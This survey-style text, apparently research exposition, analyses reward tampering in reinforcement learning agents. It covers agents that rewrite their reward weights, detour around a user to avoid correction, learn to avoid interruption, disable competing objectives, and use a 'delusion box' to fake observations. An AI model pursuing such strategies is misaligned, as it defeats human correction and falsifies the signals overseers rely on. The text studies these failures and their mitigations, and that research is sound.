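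The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows the effect. Its starting parameters are wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. With at most one object of each kind in the goal area, four plans earn these scores per time step:

| Plan | Scored by the parameters in force at the time | Scored by the starting parameters | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
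| Visit the user, deliver the rock | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user, deliver the rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Set both parameters to +1, deliver both | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Rewriting both weights was the best plan under the old objective, and under the new one it scores lower than delivering the rock. But the plan the designers want comes last under the new objective, because the agent judges it by the faulty weights.

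### From Gödel machines to a theorem

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, according to Everitt and colleagues, who cite the 2007 version of his work. He was designing a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives the program a utility function, which formally states its goal, and a component that searches for proofs. The program changes its code only after proving that the change yields more utility than leaving the code alone. It can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better by the standards of the old one.

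This rule protects the reward function from tampering, but not its inputs. Schmidhuber's example utility function adds up reward inputs, so a program using it still gains by controlling those inputs. He mentions a task in which the program earns reward by repeatedly activating a pleasure centre as fast as possible. The program may then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

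In 2011 Daniel Dewey described what he called an observation-utility maximiser, which applies a utility function to its history of observations and actions instead of predicting a reward signal. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant write that an advanced reinforcement learner works against its designers' attempts to stop it from wireheading, while an observation-utility agent does not have this problem. The agent can still learn its utility function over time, but it cannot treat the function as a black box that only outputs numbers.

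In the same year, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that can modify themselves. Their related paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describes four kinds of agent that can control their own inputs through a "delusion box". The box defeated the purpose of three of them, and only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected. A stable utility function does not solve the separate problem of falsified inputs.

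Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not modify its utility function if it evaluates futures with its current function and makes a modification only when that strictly increases value. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that this shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. They wanted a guarantee for every optimal policy, so that safety would not depend on which one the agent followed.

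The model gives the agent more power than any real system has. Each action combines an act in the world with a free choice of the utility function for the next step. In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves and receives a reward that depends on whether each move is legal and on who wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent scores the future with the replacement function, typing the command gets the highest possible score. If it uses the original function, which still counts rewards from the game, the command earns nothing and leaves the agent with no reason to win.

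Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how a modification would change its later behaviour and evaluates the results with its current utility function. "Harmless" here means only that the agent does not damage its own goal. The goal may still be a bad one, and people may be unable to change it.

### Two ways of predicting later actions

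A reward function may change without tampering, for example when a user corrects it. An agent that always follows its current function may then undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area and, after the correction, clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues (2021) call this time-inconsistency and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

A *change-anticipating* agent (the paper's term is "TI-considering") predicts that its later actions will follow its later reward function, but it scores the outcome with its current one. If the reward function changed, the agent's later actions would score badly under the current function. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its reward function as it is. Stephen Omohundro described this drive towards goal preservation in 2008.

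A *change-ignoring* agent ("TI-ignoring") plans as if it will follow its current reward function for the rest of the episode, even when an action is about to change that function. A change in the function's parameters therefore does not affect how the agent scores any plan. Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea from work by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

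The two designs lead to different results, which Everitt and colleagues state as numbered claims:

- Claim 2: if reward functions are private, uninformative and state-based, the only instrumental goal that a change-anticipating agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it.
- Claim 3: if reward functions are private and state-based, a change-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

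In Claim 2, the reward function is preserved if every later policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one, even if the parameters change. For example, doubling both weights in the grid would not change the agent's choices.

The incentive to preserve the function is also limited. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) defines an agent that uses its current function to score its next reward and all later rewards, and describes simulations in which such an agent fails to preserve that function. Preservation is a means to a higher score, so an agent can give it up when something else raises the score more, such as a large enough payment for accepting new weights.

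### Where the assumptions fail

A reward function is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A function that others can read may not be private, because they can respond to it directly. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that changes its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose a trader lends tools only to robots whose code rewards sharing. A change-anticipating robot has to weigh the value of the tools against the disadvantage of becoming a robot that shares. A change-ignoring robot sees no such disadvantage, because it expects to behave as before once it has the tools. The change-ignoring robot is usually indifferent to changes in its reward function, but it can have the stronger reason to make this one.

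Reward functions are *uninformative* if the agent can learn nothing from them about how the world will respond to its actions. If they are informative, a change-anticipating agent might tamper to see how the user reacts. For example, a user who knows that a bridge is unsafe might repair the reward function and add a penalty for crossing the bridge, and the agent would learn something useful about the bridge from that penalty. Claim 3 does not need to assume that reward functions are uninformative, because a change-ignoring agent plans as if it will never see its later reward functions.

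The last assumption is that rewards are *state-based*, meaning that the score for a future moment depends on the state at that moment, not on which reward function the agent has by then. Designers could violate this assumption if they tried to protect the reward function by penalizing any change to it. The current function would then give lower scores to futures in which the user has corrected it, so even a change-ignoring agent would have a reason to avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues considered such a penalty in 2016 and found it unnecessary for their theorem. They also thought it would be hard to write one that still allowed useful modifications, such as those that make the agent compute faster.

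### The cost in accepting correction

In the drawing of the grid, the user's tile is directly below the agent's starting tile, on the shortest route to the rocks and the diamond. Going around it takes two extra steps. The change-anticipating agent predicts that visiting the user would turn it into a diamond collector, and its current reward function gives −1 for delivering a diamond. So it takes the detour, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks.

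If every route to the rocks led past the user, the agent would do better by its current reward function to stand still for the whole episode than to be corrected. Standing still leaves the goal area empty and scores 0 at every step, while being corrected and then delivering the diamond scores −1.

Avoiding the user is a form of reward-function tampering because it prevents the user from correcting a wrong reward function. An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function has a reason to stop anyone else from correcting it, even though the agent no longer has a reason to rewrite the function itself.

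The change-ignoring agent starts with the same faulty weights and also plans to deliver a rock. It wrongly predicts that its reward function will favour rocks whatever happens, so it calculates no benefit from going round the user. It takes the short route, and the user corrects the weights. At the next step the agent plans again with the corrected function and goes for the diamond, as intended.

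This good result depends partly on the layout. The change-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function, so it has no reason to seek a correction. If the user stood off the shortest route, the agent would walk past and deliver the rock. Some mistakes would also remain after a later correction, because the agent can push objects but not pull them, and a rock may get stuck in the goal area. Everitt and colleagues note that agents learning the intended reward from data can plan for several possible future reward functions, which may make them more careful about such side effects.

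The better design depends on where the threat comes from. A change-anticipating agent protects a good reward function from accidents and intruders. A change-ignoring agent lets the user repair a bad one, but it doesn't resist an intruder any more than it resists the user. The 2016 theorem required anticipation because, if a forecast leaves out the effects of self-modification, every possible replacement function gets the same score and the agent has no reason to avoid a harmful one.

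### What the method needs and what it leaves open

To judge futures by its current reward function, an agent needs a model that predicts future states and a way to compute the reward for states that have not occurred. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives rewards only for the states it visits. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call the ability to score unvisited states "query access". They expect most algorithms that plan with a model of the world to be fairly easy to adapt to this method, and those that learn without one to be harder. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, add that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the parameters of its reward function.

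A change-ignoring agent can score every policy with the current reward function and choose the best. A change-anticipating agent must also predict how the function's parameters will change. It starts from the last decision, finds the best action for each combination of state and parameters, and uses those results to plan the previous decision. In the grid, the two weights have four possible combinations, so the agent has four times as many cases to solve.

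Some standard learning algorithms may favour one design without anyone intending it. The 2021 paper suggests that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be change-anticipating, while Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, may be change-ignoring. This difference affects only how the agent treats its own future behaviour. An agent using either algorithm can still learn to tamper if it trains on the reward it receives.

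Even a perfect implementation would faithfully pursue a wrong reward function, and it would still be open to falsified inputs.

The claims also assume that the agent maximises the stated sum. A trained network might pursue something else, a possibility that Everitt and colleagues do not analyse. Developers often stop training a system before they deploy it. According to the 2019 paper, the system then no longer receives any reward, but it acts as if it were maximising the reward function it had during training. If it does not read the current reward parameters, editing them will have no effect on its behaviour until someone trains it again.

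### A learning agent with two value functions

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the grid based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players change the rules by pushing words. The reward function correctly rewards diamonds at first. There are more rocks than diamonds, so an agent can earn more reward by pushing the word "reward" to make rocks count instead.

A standard learner soon did so. The agent that used its current reward function did not, and it was much better at collecting diamonds, though it received less observed reward. Since the reward function was right from the start, the experiment tested only whether an agent would leave a good function alone, not whether it would accept the correction of a bad one.

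The agent had no model of the world. It learned one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and the current reward description determined which one it maximised. Separate reward channels are useful here because a single value function trained on the combined reward would learn that pushing the word increases reward. The separate functions learn only how to obtain rocks or diamonds, and pushing the word helps with neither. The protection comes from applying the current weights to the separate values, and it assumes that both counts are accurate. If the agent pushes the word by accident, it switches to collecting rocks.

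### Checking each experience before learning from it

Evgenii Opryshko, Umangi Jain and Igor Gilitschenski built a more general version for agents that do not know their reward function and have to learn it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, they treat each new experience as a possible change to what the agent values. An experience consists of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. Before adding it to the memory from which the agent learns, the method works as follows:

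1. It compares the reward received with the reward that the agent's learned model predicts. If they nearly match, it stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It simulates the behaviour of both copies and scores them with the original agent's current estimates.
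4. It stores the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

The agent scores a simulated run of $n$ steps by adding up the rewards that its learned model predicts, plus an estimate of the value of everything after the last step, with later amounts reduced by the discount factor $\gamma$. The reward model and the value estimate stay fixed during the comparison. The agent must first learn both from experiences that contain no reward hacking, because otherwise it has no standard for recognising a hack.

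The researchers tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. They compared it with an "oracle" agent that trained on the intended reward. They also tested a simpler method that learns a reward model from the initial data, freezes it, and trains on its predictions without checking any experiences, which amounts to judging everything by the initial reward function.

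| Task | How the agent can inflate its reward | Frozen reward model matches the oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Press a cell worth +5, which moves the box the wrong way | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present | No |
| Tomato Watering | Enter a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that makes each rock worth +10 | Yes |
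| Reacher (robot arm) | Hold the arm in one small region for 15 steps to earn +50 | Yes |
| Ant (walking robot) | Hit the ground hard at speed to trigger a faulty sensor | Yes |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Run with the front tip low enough to trigger a faulty sensor | Yes |

With the full method, final performance on the intended task was comparable to the oracle's in all seven environments, while the ordinary learners exploited the flaws. Tomato Watering is a qualified success. The method worked there only when the researchers gave it a world model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes, and it did not detect the false observations by itself.

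The frozen model's five successes suggest that keeping an early reward function is often enough if the function is good. In Absent Supervisor the function was not good, and nine of the ten runs ended below the oracle's worst result. In one Ant run, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model without changing it, driving its predicted reward far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed.

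The timing of the check also matters. A version that compared the agent before and after a single learning step did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value estimates had already begun to shift in favour of the hack, so the hack passed the check. Training the copies for longer reveals the change in behaviour before the original agent's estimates shift.

The method needed little initial data. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in a version without the hack were enough for the method to work in all ten runs, although most had not yet learned the best policy. Without this training, it did no better than an ordinary learner. It became less reliable when the later environment looked different from the initial one. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, a purely visual change, made detection less consistent.

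Opryshko and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that can slip through. If the score is always within $\epsilon$ of the true intended return, the method rejects any experience that would lower that return by more than $2\epsilon$. When the simulation is exact, $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q,$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors in the reward model and the value estimate. The gridworld settings were $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$. With a reward error of 0.05 and a perfect value estimate, a loss of about 1.6 could go unnoticed, on a scale where earning 1 at every step forever is worth 20. The actual error may be much larger in situations that the initial data never covered, and those include the hacks.

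Checking takes a lot of computation. In the listed gridworld settings, each of the two copies is trained for 5,000 steps every time an experience triggers a check. Because most experiences do not trigger one, training the simulated robots took only 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. The main experiments also simulated the copies with each environment's true dynamics, which would not be available for most real tasks. A learned model worked as well in Box Moving, the only task where the researchers tried one.

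The method is likely to resist correction, as a change-anticipating agent does, because it also predicts how learning would alter its later behaviour and judges the result by its current standards. Suppose it had learned from the faulty weights in the original rocks-and-diamonds grid. After it visited the user, delivering a diamond would earn +1, although the reward model predicted −1. A copy trained on this experience would go on to collect diamonds, so the method would give that copy a low score under the old estimates and discard the experience. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial evaluator can lock in bad preferences. Their version of Rocks and Diamonds has a switch in place of the user, and none of their seven tasks includes a person who corrects a wrong reward.

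## Changing the weights, and objectives that switch one another off

The agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid left both counts truthful and changed their weights. An agent can change other aggregators in the same way. Suppose two secured channels read 0.9 and 0.3, and the aggregator averages them to 0.6. An agent that scores the future by whatever rule is in force at the time can move all the weight to the first channel and score 0.9 for the same work. It can also drop the second job and spend the effort on the first. If nothing fixes the sum of the weights, it can raise its score by doubling them. A minimum rule is no safer, because the agent can replace it with a maximum and raise the score from 0.3 to 0.9.

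An agent that judges possible futures by its current weights gains nothing from a change to those weights in itself, but it may still let them change if something else makes the change worthwhile.

### Payments for new weights

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, studies agents whose surroundings pay them to let their weights change. The world supplies several goods, and the vector $\mathbf{x}_k$ lists how much of each the agent gains at step $k$. A second vector, $\boldsymbol\theta_k$, holds the weights in force at that step. Multiplying each amount by its weight and adding the results gives the value of the step, $\mathbf{x}_k\cdot\boldsymbol\theta_k$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent can score its future from step $n$ in two ways:

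$$U_n=\sum_{k\ge n}\gamma^{k-n}\,\mathbf{x}_k\cdot\boldsymbol\theta_k,\qquad V_n=\sum_{k\ge n}\gamma^{k-n}\,\mathbf{x}_k\cdot\boldsymbol\theta_n.$$

$U_n$ is the standard objective, which gives the agent a reason to rewrite its weights, and $V_n$ is current-reward-function evaluation.

The first environment has two goods, so the weights form an arrow of length 1 on a plane. If the agent refuses to change its weights at a given step, it receives 0.9 units of goods in the direction of the arrow. If it accepts the change, it receives a full unit and the arrow turns by 1.8 degrees. After 50 changes the agent values only the second good. After 100, its weights are the exact opposite of those it started with.

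Refusing for ever is worth $0.9/(1-\gamma)$ by either score. An agent that always accepts gets 1 per step by the weights in force, but by its starting weights it gets

$$V_0=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\cos\frac{k\pi}{100}=\frac{1-\gamma c}{1-2\gamma c+\gamma^2},\qquad c=\cos\frac{\pi}{100}.$$

| Discount factor | Scored by | Always refuse | Accept once, then refuse | Always accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
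| 0.9 | Weights in force at each step | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | Starting weights | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | Weights in force at each step | 90.0 | 90.1 | 100.0 |
| 0.99 | Starting weights | 90.0 | 90.06 | 9.7 |

Always accepting is worthwhile for the agent only if its discount factor is below about 0.91. At 0.9, it discounts distant steps enough that the drift doesn't outweigh the gain from accepting. At 0.99, always accepting loses it almost nine tenths of the reward it could have had.

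Accepting payments is sometimes the right choice. In the post's second environment, each payment switches the weights between two settings, and the payments are worth taking under either setting. In an invented example, an agent cares only about apples on some days and only about pears on others. Each day, it can have one piece of the fruit it wants, or two of each fruit if it lets its preference switch. Whichever fruit it wants now, it gets more of that fruit by always taking the second offer.

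The post therefore proposes a standard called *caution*, which applies where the agent always has at least one action that leaves the weights alone. A cautious agent does at least as well in the long run, judged by its current weights, as an optimal agent would in the same environment with every weight-changing action removed. A cautious agent may still change its weights. Caution is weaker than requiring the agent always to maximise $V_n$, which may be impossible. For example, if the environment forces one set of weights on even steps and another on odd steps, the agent must sometimes do badly by one of them.

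### Why one more payment looks harmless

Q-learning and SARSA make different assumptions about what the agent will do next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that walks beside a cliff and sometimes takes a random step while it is learning. Q-learning assumes that the best step will follow, so the agent learns the short route along the edge and occasionally falls off. SARSA accounts for the random steps, so the agent learns a longer route away from the edge.

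The post gives both methods a vector of values for each action, $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$, with one entry per good. Both choose the action whose vector scores highest by the current weights. After each step they move the stored vector a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new estimate:

$$\mathbf{Q}(s_n,a_n)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{Q}(s_n,a_n)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{x}_n+\gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s_{n+1},a')\right].$$

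In Q-learning, $a'$ is the action that has the highest estimated value at the next state under the *old* weights, $\boldsymbol\theta_n$. In SARSA, $a'$ is the action the agent takes there, which it normally chooses using the *new* weights, $\boldsymbol\theta_{n+1}$.

According to the post, Q-learning ends up accepting every payment in both environments. The reason is easiest to see in an agent that plans the whole future on Q-learning's assumption. With a discount factor of 0.99, accepting once and then refusing forever is worth 90.06 by the agent's current weights, while never accepting is worth 90. So the agent accepts one payment, planning to refuse the rest. At the next step its weights are slightly different but the calculation is the same, so it accepts again. It never starts refusing, and by its original weights it ends up with 9.7.

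However, the simple update rule does not quite carry out that plan. It uses the old weights to choose only the next action, and the stored vector for that action reflects choices made with later weights. Suppose the agent keeps one vector per action for each setting of the weights, and always accepts. With a discount factor of 0.99, accepting then has a value of about 27.6 and refusing about 28.3. The agent would prefer to refuse, so the rule cannot settle on always accepting. The post's claim does hold for an agent that uses today's weights throughout its forecast, as a planner can.

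### Why SARSA accepts only occasionally

For SARSA, the value of accepting a payment depends on whether the agent usually accepts them. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that otherwise never accepted would benefit from accepting once, because it would gain 0.1 immediately and lose only about 0.04 over the rest of the future from the small turn of the arrow. If the agent always accepted, refusing once would be worth 10.5, compared with 9.7 for accepting, because refusing delays all the later drift by a step.

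Neither habit is stable, so the agent should settle somewhere between the two. Accepting and refusing have equal value when it accepts about one offer in 155. The post searches numerically for the best acceptance rate and gets a similar result. The best rate is close to zero for discount factors above 0.99 and 100% for those below about 0.9. The post also claims that SARSA always accepts in the second environment.

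Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related result for "Newcomblike" problems, in which the environment can respond to the agent's policy. A learner that chooses actions by their estimated values can converge to a policy only if every action it chooses is optimal given that policy. Always refusing does not meet this condition in the first payment environment, and neither does always accepting when the discount factor is 0.99.

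The post outlines proofs for its claims about the two environments, with numerical help for SARSA in the first. That SARSA is cautious in general is only a conjecture, but part of it follows from a short argument. Suppose that the agent treats the weights as part of the state, has stopped exploring and has settled on a policy worth $V$ by its current weights. The policy must be at least as good as refusing once and then carrying on as before, so

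$$V\ge 0.9+\gamma V,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V\ge\frac{0.9}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is what the agent would have earned if nobody had offered it payments. The same reasoning applies in other environments to any action that leaves the weights unchanged. So SARSA is cautious if it converges, but the argument doesn't show that it will converge, and an agent that is still learning may lose a lot.

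### Tampering without a reason to tamper

These results may seem to conflict with the finding that an agent which ignores future changes to its reward function has no instrumental goal to influence it. That agent makes the same forecast as the one that keeps taking one last reward, so it would have no reason to change its weights and yet would let them reverse.

The agent accepts the offer for the extra 0.1, and changing the weights is a side effect. It would accept just as readily if the environment offered the extra 0.1 without changing the weights, and it would have no reason to accept the change without the extra 0.1. The finding rules out tampering as a means to more reward, but it does not show that the agent has any reason to avoid tampering when something else makes the action attractive.

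Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that an agent which ignores the effects of self-modification gives every modification the same score. When two options tie, even a tiny extra reward for one of them determines which the agent chooses.

In the first environment the tie is not quite exact, because the environment supplies whichever goods the agent currently values. The weights therefore affect the world directly, and even an agent that ignores its own future changes counts a loss of about 0.04 for each turn. If the goods on offer did not depend on the weights, the agent would count no loss, and anyone could get it to accept a change to its weights in return for almost nothing.

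According to the post, Q-learning plans as if nothing will change its later choices, which is why it accepts bad payments and also why people can safely interrupt it. SARSA takes such changes into account, but this means it can also learn to avoid being interrupted or corrected.

A related test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) changes the agent's behaviour but not its reward. On the way to a gold coin worth 50, the agent can drink whisky, which makes it move erratically. SARSA learns that drinking leads to poor results, because it learns from its own erratic moves. Q-learning learns to act well even when pushed off course, which is normally an advantage, but it does not learn to avoid the whisky.

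*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found that whether a method is "on-policy" or "off-policy" does not predict how an agent responds when something overrides its actions. That distinction is the usual explanation for why SARSA, an on-policy method that learns about the policy it follows, differs from Q-learning, which is off-policy. But one way of extending SARSA to handle overridden actions is still on-policy and eventually behaves just like Q-learning. Designers can also deliberately stop SARSA from taking future policy changes into account. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a corrective reward equal to the difference between the update under the old policy and the update under the new one. With that correction, SARSA learns as if the policy had never changed. For Q-learning the correction is zero. The incentive to tamper therefore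 depends on which later behaviour the update assumes, and the algorithm's name does not reliably indicate this.

### Weights that people are meant to change

Vamplew and colleagues want people to be able to change the aggregator, the function that weighs the agent's rewards, despite the weakness described above. An agent trained on a single combined reward has to learn a new policy whenever the combination changes, and it performs badly in the meantime. If the agent keeps the rewards separate, it can learn policies for many possible combinations in advance, which they call *multi-policy learning*. When laws or preferences change, the agent switches to a policy it already has, or shows people the alternatives and lets them choose.

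One way to do this is to work backwards from the end of a task, keeping every result that would be best under some set of weights and discarding the rest. An ordinary learner keeps only one best result. A neural network can replace the explicit list of results. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan aim to train an agent without knowing the weights in advance and have it adapt to a new task after only a few examples.

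Multi-policy learning finds the best policy for each set of weights by assuming that the agent will keep those weights permanently. If the agent's own actions can change the weights, this assumption makes an action that earns one last reward but changes the weights look harmless. Vamplew and colleagues do not discuss that case. In the case they describe, people change the function from outside, and the assumption does no harm because the agent neither resists the change nor seeks it.

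Byrnes makes a more modest proposal in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. Many learning systems have one part that suggests actions and another, the value function, that estimates how much reward each suggestion will lead to. Byrnes would change only the value function, so that it predicts each component of the reward separately. The system would then compare plans by adding up the predicted components. If these predictions are as accurate as a single prediction of the total reward, the system makes the same choices it would have made with that single prediction.

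The benefit comes when people want to inspect or change the system. Suppose an office assistant compares two plans. Tidying the shared files scores 5 for following instructions and 1 for praise from colleagues. Writing a flattering newsletter scores 2 for following instructions and 6 for praise. The totals are 6 and 8, so the assistant writes the newsletter. Its operators can see that most of the newsletter's score comes from praise. If they set the weight on praise to zero, the totals become 5 and 2, and the assistant tidies the files instead.

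With a single combined value, the change would take effect slowly. Byrnes compares this to a person who suddenly stops caring about being admired. The person may go on telling jokes, and watching football to fit in with friends, because each habit fades only after it has repeatedly gone unrewarded. The simplest value-learning methods pass a change in reward back by one step per episode, so a habit twenty steps before the reward would take about twenty episodes to respond. Byrnes argues that operators who have just found a dangerous fault in a reward cannot wait that long.

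The part that suggests actions still lags behind. The assistant would keep thinking of newsletters, and might sometimes write one out of habit, but it would find the idea unattractive whenever it compared values. Byrnes expects this to be safe enough because he thinks that new and clever plans are the dangerous ones and that a system would almost certainly check their value. If the stored predictions describe what usually followed an action under the old weights, they will also be somewhat wrong once the agent behaves differently, and reweighting does not correct this.

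Byrnes described the idea as brainstorming and had found no tests of it. Commenters pointed him to "successor features", an existing technique that does much the same. It predicts how much of each relevant feature will follow an action, so changing the weights immediately gives new values. Another commenter objected that the delay affects only agents without a model of the world, because an agent that simulates the future would see at once that praise had become worthless. Byrnes did not fully agree, but said the point no longer mattered much because he now thought the brain already works roughly as he proposed. He estimated that the idea would require a few percent more computation.

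### Who can reach the weights

A control that lets operators change an agent's motives immediately can also be used by anyone else who reaches it, including the agent. An agent that maximises $U_n$ has the strongest reason to use it, and separate channels make changing its motives easier because it only has to alter a short list of weights.

A change-anticipating agent has no such reason, but it may keep its operators away from the control. That would defeat Byrnes's purpose, since the control is there in case the current weights turn out to be wrong. A change-ignoring agent leaves the control open to both operators and intruders, so its designers have to block unauthorised changes by some means outside the agent, such as storing the weights on a machine that the agent can read but not write to.

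Even with such a lock, if the weights follow what users say they want, an agent can change the weights by influencing the users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises this problem as a Dynamic Reward MDP. This extends the usual model of states, actions and rewards with a set $\Theta$ of possible reward functions, which represent preferences that people may hold at different times and that the system can influence. The paper compares eight natural definitions of aligned behaviour in this setting. Each may either allow undesirable influence or make the system too risk-averse to be practical.

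This is a serious problem for Vamplew and colleagues' proposal. They want the agent to follow changes in human preferences as quickly as possible, but the agent could cause some of those changes itself. If it refused to follow any change, the adjustable function would be pointless. The designers need a way to distinguish the changes the agent caused from those it did not, and a list of separate rewards does not contain that information.

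### What separate readings reveal

Byrnes also wants people to be able to see why a plan looks attractive. It is unclear whether they would also see that an agent had seized a channel or was about to.

The separate values often would not reveal tampering. If a cleaning robot planned to cover its camera with a photograph of a spotless floor, the plan would have a very high value for cleanliness, but so would a plan to scrub the floor. Each value shows how much of one reward the agent expects, not how the agent will get it. Operators might still notice that one value had jumped while the others had barely changed, or that a plan with no cleaning in it had a perfect expected score. The tampering would be harder to notice if the robot took control of every reward channel, or set the false reading to a believable 0.8.

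The readings help more when someone has tampered with the weights. If operators keep their own copy of the authorised weights and can see the component values of each plan, they can work out which plan the agent should have chosen. In the office example, they would expect the assistant to tidy the files once praise had a weight of zero. If it wrote another newsletter, either it had acted out of habit or it was using different weights. Operators couldn't check this from a single combined number, because it doesn't show how much each part contributed. The check works only if the component values are true, so the channels still need protection.

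### When one objective gives a reason to disable another

Smith and colleagues describe a danger specific to agents with several objectives. If the objectives conflict strongly, they write, the agent may have an incentive to modify or eliminate some of them to get a higher overall reward. With the wrong framework, each objective could give the agent a reason to interfere with the others. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work on this question but consider the question unresolved.

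Whether the danger is real depends on what does the scoring. Smith and colleagues mention an agent with two objectives, making money and avoiding harm to its surroundings. Suppose that it can work carefully, work recklessly, or switch off the second objective first and then work recklessly. The numbers are invented:

| Plan | Money | Harm | One planner, both current objectives | One planner, objectives in force later | Money alone |
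|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Work recklessly | 9 | −10 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| Switch off the harm objective, then work recklessly | 9 | −10 | −1 | 9 | 9 |

A single planner that adds up both current objectives gains nothing by switching off the harm objective, because the harm still happens and the planner still counts it. If the planner instead scores each future by the objectives it will have by then, switching off the harm objective removes the 10-point loss, so the planner chooses the last plan. This is the same mistake as maximising $U_n$, with a weight set to zero.

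The last column matters if each objective has its own controller. Some robots work roughly this way, with independent components that each handle one aspect of behaviour and compete or cooperate to determine what the robot does. Suppose the money controller proposes plans and the harm controller can veto them. The money controller can get only 5 while the veto works, but 9 if it disables the harm controller. It has an incentive to do so even if it judges the future entirely by its current objective, because that objective never included the harm. The harm controller also has a reason to disable the money controller, which keeps proposing reckless plans.

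A single planner may ignore an objective without disabling it. If money had a weight of 0.9 and harm a weight of 0.1, careful work would score 4.5 and reckless work 7.1, so the agent would work recklessly with both objectives running. One objective can outweigh another even when neither can interfere with the other, so finding all the objectives intact is weak evidence that the agent is respecting them all.

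A single planner that scores plans with all its current objectives can also do better by switching one off when the aggregator is not a weighted sum. Suppose a robot works for two days and its score is the lower of its total production and its total maintenance. In a day it can do 1 unit of either job, or 0.4 units of each if it divides its time. The best plan is to produce on the first day and do maintenance on the second, which gives 1 unit of each and a score of 1.

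The plan fails if the robot starts each day without a record of what it has already done. On the second morning it considers only the day ahead, when doing one job would leave the other at zero, so it divides its time. Its totals are then 1.4 and 0.4, for a score of 0.4. A robot that foresees this can divide its time on both days and score 0.8. It can score 1 by producing on the first day and switching off its production objective overnight, so that it does only maintenance on the second.

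Here the robot switches off an objective to take an action that both objectives favor. It does this because it doesn't remember the rewards it has already collected. Vamplew and colleagues point out that with a rule of this kind, the best decision may depend on those rewards as well as on the state of the world, so they recommend adding the running totals to the agent's inputs. The robot would then see on the second morning that it had produced 1 unit and maintained nothing, and it would choose maintenance without switching off either objective.

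## Falsifying what the channels observe

An agent can raise its reward by falsifying what the channels read, without changing its reward function or its aggregator. Ring and Orseau modelled this with the *delusion box*, an imaginary device between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent acts on the world and writes a small program for the box. The box runs the program on the observation the world produces and passes the output to the agent. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged.

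A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does not know in advance that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box being there, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box is there and it behaves honestly. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if honest work would earn the full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

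$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The agent tampers once it is about 71% sure of the box if honest work earns 0.6, or about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. A higher reward for honest work can therefore delay the tampering, but an agent that keeps gathering evidence about a real box will eventually pass either threshold.

### A fixed function that reads observations

Ring and Orseau also describe a goal-seeking agent. Its utility function is fixed and gives 1 when the goal is reached, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting it. However, the function tests for the goal only by checking for a sequence of observations, and the agent can program the box to produce that sequence.

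This agent halves the value of success for every step it has to wait. Suppose honest work takes ten steps and the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success takes three. Honest work is then worth $2^{-10}$ and the box at least $P\cdot 2^{-3}$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds 1/128. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent this.

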